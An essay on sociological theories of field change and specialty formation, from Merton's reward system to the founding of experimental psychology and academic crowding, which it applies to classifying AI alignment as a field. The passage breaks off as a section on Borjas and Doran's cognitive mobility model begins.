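# Why scientists change field and how new fields form: sociological theories and what they predict for AI alignment

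## Disciplines, specialties and scientists who change field

Sociologists, economists and bibliometricians (who study science through counts of publications and citations) have proposed several explanations of how researchers move between fields and how new fields form. Many moves change only the researcher's own list of publications. Others bring enough people together to produce a new field with its own courses, journals and jobs. AI alignment, research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend, is a young field that still takes in people from older ones, so these explanations can be applied to it before anyone knows how it will develop.

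The subject took shape in the 1960s. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled that American sociologists then had little interest in science. She said much of the impetus came from two people outside sociology, Derek de Solla Price, a physicist and historian who measured the growth of science, and Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Price gathered several researchers, including Crane, for a small conference in his office at Yale. Their first studies had the modest aim of finding out whether scientists working on the same problems formed social groups at all, or only read one another's papers without being in touch.

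### Discipline, specialty and research area

A discipline is a large field with its own university departments, degrees and job market. Hammarfelt reviewed definitions of the term for an encyclopedia of knowledge organization and found that the most careful ones rest more on organization than on subject matter. In Stephen Turner's definition, people with a degree of a certain name hold the posts that let them award degrees of that name, and the universities that employ them exchange students. *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2013) adds that a large number of colleges must have a department that grants degrees in the subject. Physics meets this condition, but astronomy may not, since most universities have no astronomy department.

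Hammarfelt objects that nobody can say where the line falls, and that classical languages might cease to be a discipline merely because fewer universities taught them. The objection seems right, but it matters little for studying how scientists change field, where the important thing is Turner's loop. A physicist who takes up a new topic in physics keeps the degree, the department and the job market, but may lose the use of all three by moving into biology.

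A specialty is a smaller community of researchers who work on related problems, attend the same conferences and cite one another. String theory, within physics, is an example. Price estimated that a specialty has about 100 authors, and later estimates range from 250 to 600, though some communities in physics are larger. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins, quoted in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), required a specialty to have a "regular process for training and recruitment" into roles that institutions recognize as belonging to it. By this test, a few hundred researchers who cite one another would not be a specialty if nobody trained their successors.

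A research area is looser still, being any topic that people or institutions list among their interests, such as urban living. An architect, an epidemiologist and a sociologist may all work on it without having the same training, journals or job market.

### The reward system of science

Scientists give their findings away by publishing them. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1968) argued that their main reward is recognition from other scientists. Colleagues who find a published result useful credit the researcher through citations, prizes and reputation. Universities and funders then give well-regarded researchers posts, students, money and better facilities, which make it easier to produce further results and so earn more recognition.

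Warren Hagstrom, in *The Scientific Community* (1965), treated this as an exchange of information for recognition. On Hagstrom's account, money and other material rewards serve mainly to keep that exchange going. Summers describes a second exchange, in which scientists follow an employer's directives in return for the employer's rewards. The two exchanges can reward different work. For example, a company may pay a researcher well for work that colleagues elsewhere never see.

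The circle also favours people already inside it. Merton used the name "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. This happens partly because nobody can read everything, so scientists are more likely to read a paper if they recognise the author's name. Merton cites an estimate that a given chemist reads about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. His main evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, who said repeatedly that they got too much credit. Merton found their testimony more believable because they gained from the effect. That may be right, but we can't learn from these interviews about scientists who received too little recognition and left, and their accounts would be the most useful for a theory of movement.

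Knorr-Cetina, in *New developments in science studies*, reviewed six studies in which sociologists watched scientists at work, and concluded that they challenged "quasi-economic models of science", such as the exchange model. Much of what happens in a laboratory depends on local circumstances. The choice between a filter and a centrifuge, for example, may depend on speed or on who has access to the machine. This is a good reason not to treat every decision at the bench as a bid for credit. But the exchange model can explain more about a change of field, because that decision puts a post, a reputation and years of training at risk.

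Hagstrom's ranking of recognition above money is less secure. *The reward system of science* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and colleagues, 2017) discusses Chinese institutions that have paid cash for publications since the late 1990s, in amounts that could exceed a professor's annual salary. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) points out that scientists also care about the meaning their work gives to their lives. A researcher who changes field for that reason may accept less recognition and less money.

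### Paradigms and normal science

The reward system explains why scientists want their colleagues' approval, but not what those colleagues approve of. Most later writers on that question start from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is the set of theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Students absorb it largely through exemplars, the solved problems they work through in training.

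Normal science is the everyday research that a community does within its paradigm. Kuhn compared it to puzzle-solving because researchers assume that a solution exists and follow shared rules about which solutions count and how to reach them. Results that the paradigm cannot explain sometimes accumulate until the community loses confidence in it, and a revolution may then replace it with another. Some fields instead have several competing paradigms, and others have so few agreed methods that Kuhn's followers call them pre-paradigmatic. Newcomers to a pre-paradigmatic field need to learn less before they can contribute, but they also find it harder to tell what would count as a contribution.

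### Two questions about movement

Why individual scientists change field is a separate question from why a group of them becomes a lasting specialty. The two are easy to confuse because the founders of a successful field both arrived and stayed. In the 2000s and 2010s, many particle physicists shifted their effort into the study of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. Their moves need explaining, but dark matter research existed before they came. A specialty that trains its own students can also survive long after the last founder from elsewhere has retired.

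Hackett and colleagues describe the usual course of a new field. Researchers in several places begin to explore similar problems without knowing of one another, and they publish in the journals of different disciplines. Through these publications they gradually discover their common interest. They communicate more, begin to debate, and reach some agreement about problems, definitions and techniques. Associations, conferences and journals may follow, and very occasionally a new discipline. A field may start from a new instrument, a role that forms between two established occupations, a promising question, the backing of an influential interest group, or a new use for existing knowledge.

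Participants in this sequence can join for different reasons, and they may not complete it. Mullins thought that most groups fail, meaning they have no effect on the course of science. So the entry of many people into an area is not yet evidence that the area will last.

### Push, pull and the cost of moving

A scientist's decision to change field can depend on pushes, pulls and what the scientist must learn or give up to move. A push is a condition in the scientist's current field that makes staying less attractive, such as a shortage of posts or of problems worth solving. A pull is an opportunity in another field, such as a new source of funding.

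Distinguishing push from pull is useful because they produce different patterns of movement. A push alone doesn't determine where people go. If physics posts disappear, some physicists will go into finance, some into software and some into other sciences. A pull should draw people from several fields at once to the same destination. Where both operate, who goes where depends in large part on how difficult each move is.

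Particle physics after 2010 is an example. The field had invested heavily in ever larger colliders. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, began work in 2010 and found only what the field's standard theory had predicted, which made some physicists doubt that colliders had much left to offer. Meanwhile, opportunities opened in underground searches for dark matter and, from 2015, in the detection of gravitational waves. Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, studied how 2,094 physicists responded, using the abstracts of 186,162 papers on the theoretical side of the field. A statistical model sorted the vocabulary of the abstracts into 20 broad topics, and Gautheron compared each physicist's mix of topics in 2000–2009 with their mix in 2015–2019.

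Gautheron's analysis uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the lowest-cost way to shift a quantity from one arrangement to another. Let *T(i,j)* be the amount of research effort that moves from topic *i* to topic *j*, and *C(i,j)* the cost of moving one unit of it. The standard problem is to choose the *T* that minimizes the sum of *T(i,j)* × *C(i,j)* over all pairs of topics, given where the effort starts and where it must end. Gautheron did the reverse, inferring from the observed shifts the costs that would account for them. The results showed that learning costs shaped these shifts, with physicists tending to move where they could keep using what they already knew.

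Gautheron distinguishes three ways of changing topic. In conversion, a scientist applies old knowledge to a new problem. In layering, the scientist adds new knowledge to the old. In displacement, the scientist replaces an old interest and carries little over. Displacement wastes the most existing knowledge, so one would expect scientists to avoid it when they can. An earlier study of a much larger group fits that expectation. Aleta and colleagues traced 103,246 physicists over 26 years and found that most had drifted to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, often without leaving their general area of physics.

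Other people's knowledge can make changing interests easier. Physicists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed their interests more, whereas those with large networks changed less. These are associations, and a physicist who already wanted to move may well have sought out varied collaborators first. A larger limitation is that Gautheron included only people with at least five papers in each period, so anyone who left the field is missing. The median physicist in the group was 23 years into a research career by 2015. The study is good evidence about how established researchers adjust, but it offers very little on young researchers or those who quit, among whom one would expect a push to show most clearly.

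Scientists who change field face obstacles besides learning the new material. Jacobs reports the psychologist Donald Campbell's argument that every discipline has a hierarchy of topics, and that scholars who want successful careers keep to the ones their colleagues regard as central. They therefore neglect topics at the edges, even those that someone could easily master. Hiring rules can also be an obstacle. Hammarfelt notes that history departments generally expect their professors to have trained as historians, while economists are readier to accept anyone who publishes in economics journals. Moving between two fields can therefore be much harder in one direction than in the other, even though the intellectual distance is the same.

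### AI alignment and AI safety

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. A typical problem is how to train a system to be honest when a dishonest answer would score better. AI safety is a wider category that also includes evaluations (tests of what a system can do and how it behaves), robustness (reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions) and often governance (the study of laws and institutions for AI). Someone who tests whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer network works on AI safety but not necessarily on alignment. Most counts of researchers cover all of AI safety, so they overstate the number who work on alignment.

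Alignment researchers work in AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and in universities. Theories built around professors and departments are therefore hard to apply to the field. Alignment is not a discipline in Jacobs's sense, which requires a field to have its own departments in a large number of universities. Whether it is a specialty depends on how regular its training and recruitment are, and on whether a job title at a company counts as a recognized role.

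*Scientific Specialties and Technical Systems* (1984) addressed the complaint that sociologists' idea of a specialty leaves out nonscientists and research outside universities. It proposed a different unit, the technical system, which it defined as a centrally administered network of people and organizations, from several sectors and occupations, who work on a set of related technological problems. Its examples were nuclear waste research and solar power. Alignment has the mixture of sectors but no central administration, so it fits neither idea neatly.

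### The theories and their evidence

The evidence for the main theories is uneven in strength. Crane later called an influential model of how research communities grow "in a sense, highly speculative". The model described change over time, but the studies behind it covered only a single moment. In Crane's view, most later studies supported it. Citation databases now let researchers follow far more scientists for far longer, but they record what scientists published and seldom why they changed field. The last row of the table is a method for finding specialties and does not explain them.

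| Theory | Question it answers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Role hybridization | How does a new scientific role arise when people bring the methods of one profession to the problems of another? | Historical records of careers, chiefly from the founding of experimental psychology |
| Crowding | When does a shortage of posts or worthwhile problems drive researchers out of a field? | Publication and career records, notably of American mathematicians after Soviet colleagues arrived in the 1990s |
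| Status gradients and scientific capital | Who moves between fields of unequal prestige, and how much of their standing do they keep? | Historical cases and surveys of academics |
| Pivot penalty | How does a paper's impact change as its author moves further from earlier work? | Citation records for millions of papers |
| Theory groups | How does a small group with a shared programme grow into a specialty? | Case histories from biology and sociology |
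| Scientific/intellectual movements | When does a challenge to established research win support and resources? | A synthesis of earlier case studies |
| Invisible colleges and logistic growth | How does informal communication feed a field's growth, and why does the growth level off? | Publication counts and questionnaires about researchers' contacts |
| Fractal distinctions | Why do disciplines keep dividing along the same lines? | Historical and conceptual argument, mainly about the social sciences |
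| Co-citation and collaboration analysis | How can an observer detect a new specialty? | Reference lists and author lists in large databases |

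## Role hybridization and the founding of experimental psychology

Experimental psychology is the standard example of a science that people from another field helped to found. Between about 1870 and 1914, a handful of German professors began to study perception, memory and reaction times with laboratory instruments. They held chairs of philosophy, but many of their methods came from physiology. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, argued that the new science lasted because of this combination. They compared Germany with France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that the careers open to the founders mattered more than their ideas.

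### The argument, premise by premise

Ben-David and Collins start from the claim that the ideas a new science needs are usually available for a long time, and in several places, before the science begins to grow. Psychology seems to be an example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt* recounts, Immanuel Kant had argued in the eighteenth century that psychology could never be an experimental science, partly because nobody can isolate one thought from another, and partly because observing your own sadness changes it. But in 1834 the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber published a mathematical regularity in sensation. He found that Δ*I* / *I* = *k*, where *I* is the strength of a stimulus, such as a weight in the hand, Δ*I* is the smallest increase a person can notice, and *k* is a constant. If *k* were 0.05, someone holding 100 grams would notice an extra 5 grams,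 but someone holding 1,000 grams would need an extra 50.

So psychologists had an experiment, a measurement and an equation 45 years before Wilhelm Wundt founded the world's first psychology laboratory at Leipzig. Gustav Fechner extended Weber's work into psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. *Local institutionalization, discontinuity, and German textbooks of psychology, 1816-1854* (Teo, 2007) describes how psychology had already become established locally at German universities in the first half of the century. But there was not yet a continuing group of people who made their living by doing experiments on the mind.

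The next premise is that most such beginnings never develop into a science. An idea starts to grow into one when some people see in it a new occupation for themselves, as well as an interesting problem. A role, in this sense, is a recognized kind of job, with shared expectations about what its holder does and how others can qualify. Without a new role, a good result becomes a contribution to its discoverer's existing field, and students have no new occupation to train for.

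A researcher who moves from a field of high standing to one of lower standing could adopt the new field's habits, but would then lose the more respected identity. Role hybridization is a way to avoid that loss. The researcher adapts the methods of the old role to the problems of the new one and tries to get colleagues to accept the result as a new role. Ben-David had earlier applied the idea to medicine. Sigmund Freud, for example, moved from laboratory research into medical practice, which had less scientific prestige, and kept his identity as a scientist by using patients' troubles as material for research.

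Ben-David and Collins argued that physiologists in Germany had a motive to move into philosophy because it offered better chances of a chair. A German university normally had only one chair of physiology, and by the 1870s fairly young men held many of these chairs, so an ambitious physiologist might wait decades for a vacancy. In Ben-David and Collins's view, physiologists also had a motive to hybridize the two fields, because physiology had high standing, while philosophy had lost much of its prestige when the systems of Hegel and Schelling fell out of favour.

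Their explanation needs both differences. The difference in openings, which economists treat separately in their models of crowding, explains why physiologists moved to philosophy. What they did there is explained by the difference in standing, which is part of what Bourdieu would call scientific capital. If philosophy had been the more respected field, a physiologist who moved there would have had good reason to become an ordinary philosopher.

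Ben-David and Collins also distinguish role hybridization from combining ideas. Fechner combined physics, physiology and philosophy in a very fruitful way, but he did not turn the combination into a job that others could hold. Wundt is nearly the opposite case. According to Danziger (2020), in *Wilhelm Wundt and the Emergence of Experimental Psychology*, nobody can credit Wundt with a significant discovery, a genuine innovation in method or an influential theoretical generalization, and Fechner and other German experimenters have better claims on all these grounds. If that is right, Wundt's importance is hard to explain by ideas alone.

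### Forerunners, founders and followers

Ben-David and Collins classified people by their teachers and students to show who had occupied the new role. A forerunner worked on psychological questions but did not train psychologists. A founder had not studied under a psychologist, but trained students who became psychologists. A follower was a psychologist who had studied under another psychologist. Fechner was a forerunner, Wundt was a founder, and Wundt's student Oswald Külpe was a follower.

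They then drew a chart linking teachers to students, arranged by the decade in which each person obtained the habilitation, the second qualification that German scholars needed to teach at a university. Kusch (1995) reprints a version covering the 1850s to 1909 in *Psychologism*, a sociological history of the quarrel between German philosophers and psychologists. Lines connect a few founders to the next generation. Thirteen of the scholars on the original chart wrote their habilitation with Wundt.

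The chart is good evidence that a self-reproducing group had formed by 1900. It can't explain why, because whether someone counts as a forerunner or a founder depends on what their students did afterwards. Hermann Lotze, for example, was a philosopher who wrote on the physiology of the soul in the 1850s. The encyclopedia article *Wundt, Wilhelm* describes him as mentor to Franz Brentano, Carl Stumpf and G. E. Müller, all later founders. Lotze can be a forerunner only if those three learned philosophy from him and made themselves psychologists later. That may be true, but the evidence should come from what Lotze taught, not from the growth of experimental psychology after him.

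### Germany compared with other countries

The comparison between countries explains more. Théodule Ribot and Alfred Binet in France, and Alexander Bain and Francis Galton in Britain, all made serious contributions to psychology, but Ben-David and Collins argued that they had little reason to create a new occupation. Personal reputation counted for more in France than membership in a discipline, so a distinguished academic could take up psychology from an existing position. Galton had a private income and needed no academic post. The work in both countries did not give rise to long lines of teachers and students like those in Germany.

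The United States copied the role from Germany. Many young Americans studied with Wundt and went home to growing universities that could employ them. Kusch reports that the country had 43 psychology laboratories by 1900, 12 of them founded by Wundt's students. The American case limits the theory, because Germany's combination of standing and openings may have been necessary to invent the role, but other countries could copy the role without that combination.

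Four countries are too few to settle why experimental psychology began in Germany. German universities also had larger laboratories and a stronger expectation that professors would do research, and either could have favoured any experimental science. Ben-David and Collins can point out that Germany had these advantages before the 1870s too, but their explanation of the timing still depends on the state of the job market, and that part of the argument has drawn most of the criticism.

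### Wundt's career

Wundt trained as a doctor, turned to physiology, and in 1858 became assistant at Heidelberg to Hermann von Helmholtz, one of the most eminent scientists in Germany. He gave his first lectures on psychology in 1862 and became an extraordinary professor, a rank below full professor, in 1864. When Helmholtz left for Berlin in 1871, Heidelberg passed over Wundt for the chair. Wundt moved to Zurich in 1874 as professor of "inductive philosophy", and a year later to a chair of philosophy at Leipzig. The university recognized his equipment room as a laboratory in 1879.

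Wundt's blocked career can help to explain where he built experimental psychology, but not why he wanted to build it. He was a physiologist who failed to get a chair in physiology at Heidelberg, found one in philosophy elsewhere, and went on doing experiments there, which fits the theory closely. But Hatfield (2020), in *Wundt and “Higher Cognition”*, points out that Wundt had called for an "experimental psychology" in books of 1862 and 1863, well before he failed to get the Heidelberg chair. According to Kusch, Wundt also wrote in the 1863 book that most of the few original studies in recent philosophy belonged to psychology. Someone who already thought this might have moved to philosophy even with a chair of physiology on offer.

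At Leipzig, the role became one that others could learn. At the start of each semester, Wundt met with the members of the laboratory to announce the research topics, divide them into groups and name a leader for each group, usually an older member who had helped with earlier projects. An assistant taught an introductory course. The laboratory owned the records of the experiments, whether or not anyone published them. Danziger (1990), in *Las Raices Historicas del Laboratorio psicológico*, argues that this social organization is the best reason for dating experimental psychology from Wundt's laboratory. Researchers there were the first to practise it as the organized activity of a community that was aware of itself as one, and which gave rise to others like it.

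Wundt supervised 186 doctoral dissertations, and more than 600 people attended his lectures in 1912. Only about two thirds of the dissertations were on psychology, and the rest seem to have been purely philosophical. Wundt himself wrote a logic, an ethics and a system of philosophy. The journal that published the laboratory's experiments was named *Philosophische Studien* ("Philosophical Studies"), a title Wundt later called a battle cry. He chose it to claim the new psychology as part of philosophy and to keep people from confusing psychology with physiology. One would expect this of someone in a hybrid role, who had to satisfy two sets of colleagues.

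### Was philosophy the easier market?

The historian Dorothy Ross objected in 1967 that philosophy was also highly competitive, and the historian Mitchell Ash took a similar view in *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980). As Kusch summarizes their point, competence in a distinct scientific specialty could give a candidate an advantage over other philosophers. This reverses part of Ben-David and Collins's explanation, in which physiologists moved into philosophy because posts were easier to get there. On Ross and Ash's view, philosophers took up experiments because posts in philosophy were hard to get.

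The careers of Wundt's assistants support the critics. Wundt counted 17 of them up to 1909. According to Ash, five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad, while only three obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities. The other five apparently left psychology. Friedrich Schumann was an assistant to Müller and then to Stumpf for nearly twenty years, and needed a supplementary stipend for much of that time. However, these cases come mostly from the 1880s and later, when the new psychologists were adding to the competition, so they are weaker evidence of what Wundt faced in 1874.

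The founders' training is a more serious difficulty. Kusch identifies six key figures in establishing the new psychology: Wundt, Brentano, Stumpf, Müller, Hermann Ebbinghaus and Külpe. Only Wundt had no formal education in philosophy. The others had never had a physiologist's identity to defend in a less respected field. Ash thought it "most doubtful" that the interpretation applied to anyone besides Wundt, and referred readers to Danziger for other factors in Wundt's decision to change fields.

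Ben-David and Collins replied to Ross in the same journal in 1967. Ben-David kept to the thesis in *The Scientist's Role in Society* (1971), arguing that the German psychologists meant to revolutionize philosophy as an academic discipline and gain recognition for their approach. Ash complained that Ben-David offered no evidence of revolutionary intentions and did not say whether the psychologists won that recognition. The theory can better withstand criticism about the job market, because it requires only that a physiologist had a better chance of a post in philosophy than in physiology. Evidence that philosophers also struggled for posts doesn't settle that comparison.

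Kusch accepts the correction about competition but keeps the idea of the hybrid role. Whatever their reasons, Wundt and the others developed, or at least advocated, a kind of philosopher whose work blurred the line between philosophy and natural science, and both their defenders and their attackers argued about that blurring. This seems right, but it leaves a weaker theory than the original, which was meant to predict who would hybridize and when. The claim about the fields' relative standing survives better than the claim about academic openings, since philosophers who borrowed from physiology to improve their prospects were still borrowing from the more respected field.

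### The students who repudiated Wundt

A role can outlast its founder's ideas. Wundt held that mental events have their own kind of causality, which physiology can't replace, and that psychology needed both experiments and *Völkerpsychologie*, the study of the mind through language, myth and custom. Danziger showed in 1979 that Külpe rejected much of this in the 1890s. Influenced by the physicist Ernst Mach and the philosopher Richard Avenarius, Külpe wanted psychology to become a natural science that explained mental processes by the body, and he believed that every topic in psychology could be studied by experiment.

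At Würzburg, Külpe and his students tried to study thinking. An experimenter might read out a sentence such as "2 + 5 = 8", ask what the subject had experienced on hearing it, and write down the answer. Wundt called these sham experiments. He argued that in a proper experiment the observer can determine when the process occurs, follow it without disturbing it, repeat it, and vary its conditions, and that the Würzburg work met none of these requirements.

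Historians long took this quarrel to show that Wundt ruled out experiments on higher mental processes altogether, a reading Hatfield traces to Danziger and others writing around 1979. Hatfield thinks this reading goes too far, and that Wundt objected to the Würzburg methods without generally excluding thought from the laboratory. On either reading, teacher and student disagreed about what psychology was and how to do it while both held chairs of philosophy and ran laboratories. This supports the theory of role hybridization. If shared doctrine had held the group together, so deep a disagreement should have broken it up. But the laboratories went on training people, and Stumpf in Berlin regularly hired his assistants from Müller's institute in Göttingen.

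### Psychologists in philosophers' chairs

The hybrids did well in the competition for chairs. Kusch gives the figures from a count that Max Frischeisen-Köhler published in 1913. The last column follows from the others by subtraction.

| Year | Full chairs of philosophy in Germany | Held by experimental psychologists | Share | Held by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 | 39 | 3 | 7.7% | 36 |
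| 1900 | 42 | 6 | 14.3% | 36 |
| 1913 | 44 | 10 | 22.7% | 34 |

Until 1900 the psychologists gained only as many chairs as were added in philosophy, so other philosophers held as many as before. After 1900 the psychologists gained four chairs while the total grew by only two. Seven of the ten psychologists who held chairs in 1913 had studied under Wundt or one of his students.

Philosophers sometimes helped psychologists get chairs of philosophy. Wilhelm Dilthey, who criticized the dominance of "explanatory" psychology and wanted a descriptive psychology in its place, helped bring Stumpf to Berlin in the 1890s. Ash quotes a letter in which Dilthey took credit for the appointment and supposed that Wundt bore a grudge over it. Some philosophers preferred one kind of psychologist to another, so giving a chair of philosophy to a psychologist was not always a defeat for philosophers.

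The psychologists disagreed about whether to leave philosophy. Ebbinghaus wanted psychology to be independent because he feared it would otherwise remain subordinate to philosophy, and he thought it had grown too large for anyone to advance it while also teaching other subjects. Külpe agreed that experimental psychology had become a special science and suggested creating chairs for it in the medical faculties, but he wanted a separate "philosophical psychology" to continue beside it. Wundt also came to regard psychology as a science in its own right, but he opposed any institutional separation because he thought its most important questions led into metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. Stumpf rejected separation because he saw psychology as the foundation that united the branches of philosophy.

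### The petition of 1913 and role purification

The conflict reached a crisis at Marburg, home to an influential school of philosophers who followed Kant. When the school's head, Hermann Cohen, retired in 1912, the faculty put two experimental psychologists at the top of its list for his chair and appointed one of them, Erich Jaensch. Cohen's colleague Paul Natorp protested in a national newspaper. He then joined Edmund Husserl, Heinrich Rickert and three other philosophers in drawing up a petition. They collected 107 signatures and sent it to every German-language university and ministry of education.

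The petition politely described experimental psychology as an advancing discipline that now demanded a scholar's full energy, and asked governments to create separate professorships for it. Where a psychologist already held a chair of philosophy, it asked for a new chair of philosophy to make up the loss. The signatories presented these requests as being in the interest of both disciplines.

Wundt, then about 80, answered with a short book. He suspected that some of the signatories despised experiments. One signatory, whom Wundt did not name but readers could identify as Wilhelm Windelband, had joked that people now qualified for a chair of philosophy by learning to press electric buttons methodically. Wundt also feared that psychologists cut off from philosophy would become artisans, and that those who now complained of having two subjects to master would soon complain of having no work.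 He proposed that larger universities have three chairs of philosophy, one of them reserved for a psychologist who could also teach philosophy.

Karl Marbe, who had studied with Wundt, replied with statistics. Only 40.9 percent of the full professors of philosophy at German-language universities had signed. Of the signatories, 7 percent had published on modern psychology, compared with 51 percent of the non-signatories. Marbe took this to show that the signatories were less competent to judge. But the figures also fit another explanation, that philosophers who did not work on modern psychology opposed the appointments because they stood to lose from them. Paul Hensel, one of the philosophers, made a similar point when he asked whether, if judges protested that specialists in Assyrian kept getting judges' posts, anyone would expect the signatures to be in cuneiform.

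Kusch calls the philosophers' campaign role purification, the attempt to remove the elements that hybrids have brought into a role. Here the philosophers wanted to exclude experiments from the philosopher's role. They also pursued purification in their philosophical arguments. Critics used "psychologism" for the supposed mistake of basing logic or the theory of knowledge on psychology, and accusations of it peaked at about the time of the petition. Rudolf Eisler had observed in 1907 that almost every opponent of psychologism had been accused of it by someone more extreme. Kusch argues that the struggle over chairs caused the debate. Accusing a colleague of psychologism meant saying that he had conceded ground to the experimenters.

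Kusch supports this by comparing how German philosophers received two critics of psychologism. They largely ignored the mathematician Gottlob Frege, who attacked it in 1884 and 1893, but they discussed Husserl for decades after he attacked it in 1900. Kusch argues that many philosophers saw mathematicians as intruders too, so they would not use a mathematician's arguments against the psychologists. That is plausible, but the two men also differed in ways that had little to do with roles. Husserl wrote a whole book on the subject, while Frege's 1893 attack took 14 pages, and Husserl praised opponents whom Frege would have mocked. Husserl also knew leading philosophers personally, while Frege was isolated at a small university.

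The timing is better evidence. Accusations of psychologism and attacks on experimental psychology rose together before the First World War and faded after it. But the war and the hostility to science that followed it in Germany could have ended both quarrels without either having caused the other. A social cause also would not make the philosophical arguments bad. Kusch's account is most convincing on why so many philosophers cared about psychologism at the same time.

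### How psychology gained its own institutions

During the Weimar Republic (1919–1933), experimental psychologists gained none of the vacant chairs of philosophy, and philosophers took back the chairs at Bonn and Breslau. New posts for psychologists appeared elsewhere, mostly for applied work. Between 1918 and 1928, nine technical universities introduced courses and research in educational psychology or in "psychotechnics", the application of psychology to practical tasks such as selecting workers. By 1931 Germany had six full professorships specifically in psychology, mostly at technical universities and commercial academies.

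Marbe's own work shows the change. In the first decade of the century he studied what people experience when they make a judgement. In the 1920s he worked on advertising, accidents, and aptitude tests for train conductors, prison guards and dentists. By 1925 German-language journals and series in applied psychology outnumbered those in general psychology by two to one.

This was much what Wundt had feared, since psychologists doing applied work, such as testing train conductors, had little use for metaphysics. It also removed the reason for the hybrid role. In 1930 the psychologists sent the ministries a petition of their own, asking for separate full professorships of philosophy, education and psychology at every university. They conceded, much as the philosophers had said in 1913, that one person could not teach and study both philosophy and psychology.

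Turner's test requires a discipline to award its own degrees and hire the people who hold them. German psychology could not meet this test before 1941, when it got a state-recognized degree, more than 60 years after the Leipzig laboratory was founded. For most of that time, psychologists depended on philosophy for their posts. Role hybridization can explain how the first of them found a place to work. Their later independence owed more to employers who wanted practical results, an influence the theory does little to explain.

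### The general prediction and what would refute it

In general terms, the theory predicts that when a high-status field has few openings and a neighbouring, lower-status field has better ones, some researchers will move to the second field, keep the methods of their old one, and try to win acceptance for a new role. If they succeed and train successors, a specialty will start growing there sooner than in places that have the same ideas but lack these conditions. The theory also predicts that researchers who would lose little by adopting their new colleagues' identity will be absorbed into the field they enter.

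Testing this would require measuring standing and openings before knowing which fields succeeded, and including the fields that failed. Ben-David and Collins worked backwards from a science already known to have flourished. Linköping University's *the origins of new disciplines in biology* describes a project that suggests what a broader test could look like. The project follows 22 research areas over nearly two centuries and starts from a premise close to Ben-David and Collins's, that good ideas always outnumber the resources available to develop them.

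The theory would be in serious trouble if fields that met both conditions produced new roles no more often than fields that met neither. It would also be weakened if the founders of new specialties usually came from the less respected field, as most of the German psychologists did. In that case, Ross's account, in which ambitious insiders borrow a prestigious method to stand out from their rivals, would be better.

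New specialties may also form without migrants. The National Academies describe biochemistry as having grown out of partnerships that gradually became a discipline. They too observe that founders usually trained in a parent discipline and may find it uncomfortable to adopt a new professional identity, so Ben-David and Collins could still claim that a new role was necessary. But if most new roles came from long collaboration between people who had kept their old jobs, differences in standing and openings would no longer explain where those roles arose. And if a specialty lasted for generations while all its members kept working, training and recruiting as members of their old fields, even the claim that a science needs a new role would be false.

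## Crowded job markets as a reason to leave a field

Historians disputed whether the founders of experimental psychology could find jobs more easily in philosophy than in physiology. Researchers who study modern job markets have better figures, so they can estimate how crowded a field is and, in a few cases, follow the people who left.

A field can be crowded because it has too few jobs, which may force people out altogether, or too few good problems, which may lead even a professor with a secure job to work on something else.

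### The reproduction number for professors

A professor needs only one successor but may train a new PhD every two or three years throughout a career. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, measured the excess with the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which in epidemiology is the average number of people one infected person infects. Here it is the average number of PhDs a professor trains over a career, which they put at 7.8 for American engineering. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of those 7.8 can replace the professor, so about 12.8 percent of graduates can get academic posts.

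Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, give a simple formula, which assumes that an academic career lasts 20 years:

*R*₀ = (PhDs awarded per year ÷ number of professors) × 20

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 professors who together train 390 PhDs a year. Then *R*₀ is 390 ÷ 1,000 × 20, or 7.8. About 50 professors leave each year, so 390 graduates compete for 50 posts. Those who fail may try again the next year, alongside a new class. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of 500 new anthropologists a year who all want one of 100 posts. After five years, as many as 2,000 could still be looking.

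The calculation changes if universities are growing. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, count openings as the posts people vacate plus the posts universities add. If universities in the invented field add 30 posts a year, there are 80 openings, and about 20 percent of graduates get one. If the growth then stops, openings fall by more than a third in one year, although *R*₀ is still 7.8 and no professor has lost a job. A field with a high *R*₀ can therefore seem healthy as long as it keeps expanding.

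Discover magazine fairly objected that many PhDs don't want to be professors, so a sustainable *R*₀ must be higher than 1, perhaps much higher. Roy and colleagues cite a survey of 3,253 graduate students in which fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If half of the 390 graduates in the example seek other work, the rest have about a 26 percent chance of a post. The market is still crowded at those odds, and some of those who seek other work may have given up on academic work because of the odds.

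The number also depends on how a field is defined. Roy and colleagues found an average *R*₀ of 17.3 for environmental engineering alone, but 6.3 when they combined it with civil engineering, because universities report similar departments under different headings. Their figures for engineering as a whole are more dependable. They estimated that the chance of getting a post fell from 18.5 percent in 2006 to 10.9 percent in 2014, then stayed between 11.3 and 12 percent until 2021.

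### Borjas and Doran's model of cognitive mobility

*R*₀ does not explain why someone who already has a post would change topic. Borjas and Doran (2015) modelled that decision in *Cognitive Mobility*. They use "cognitive mobility" to mean a researcher's move from one set of research questions to another.

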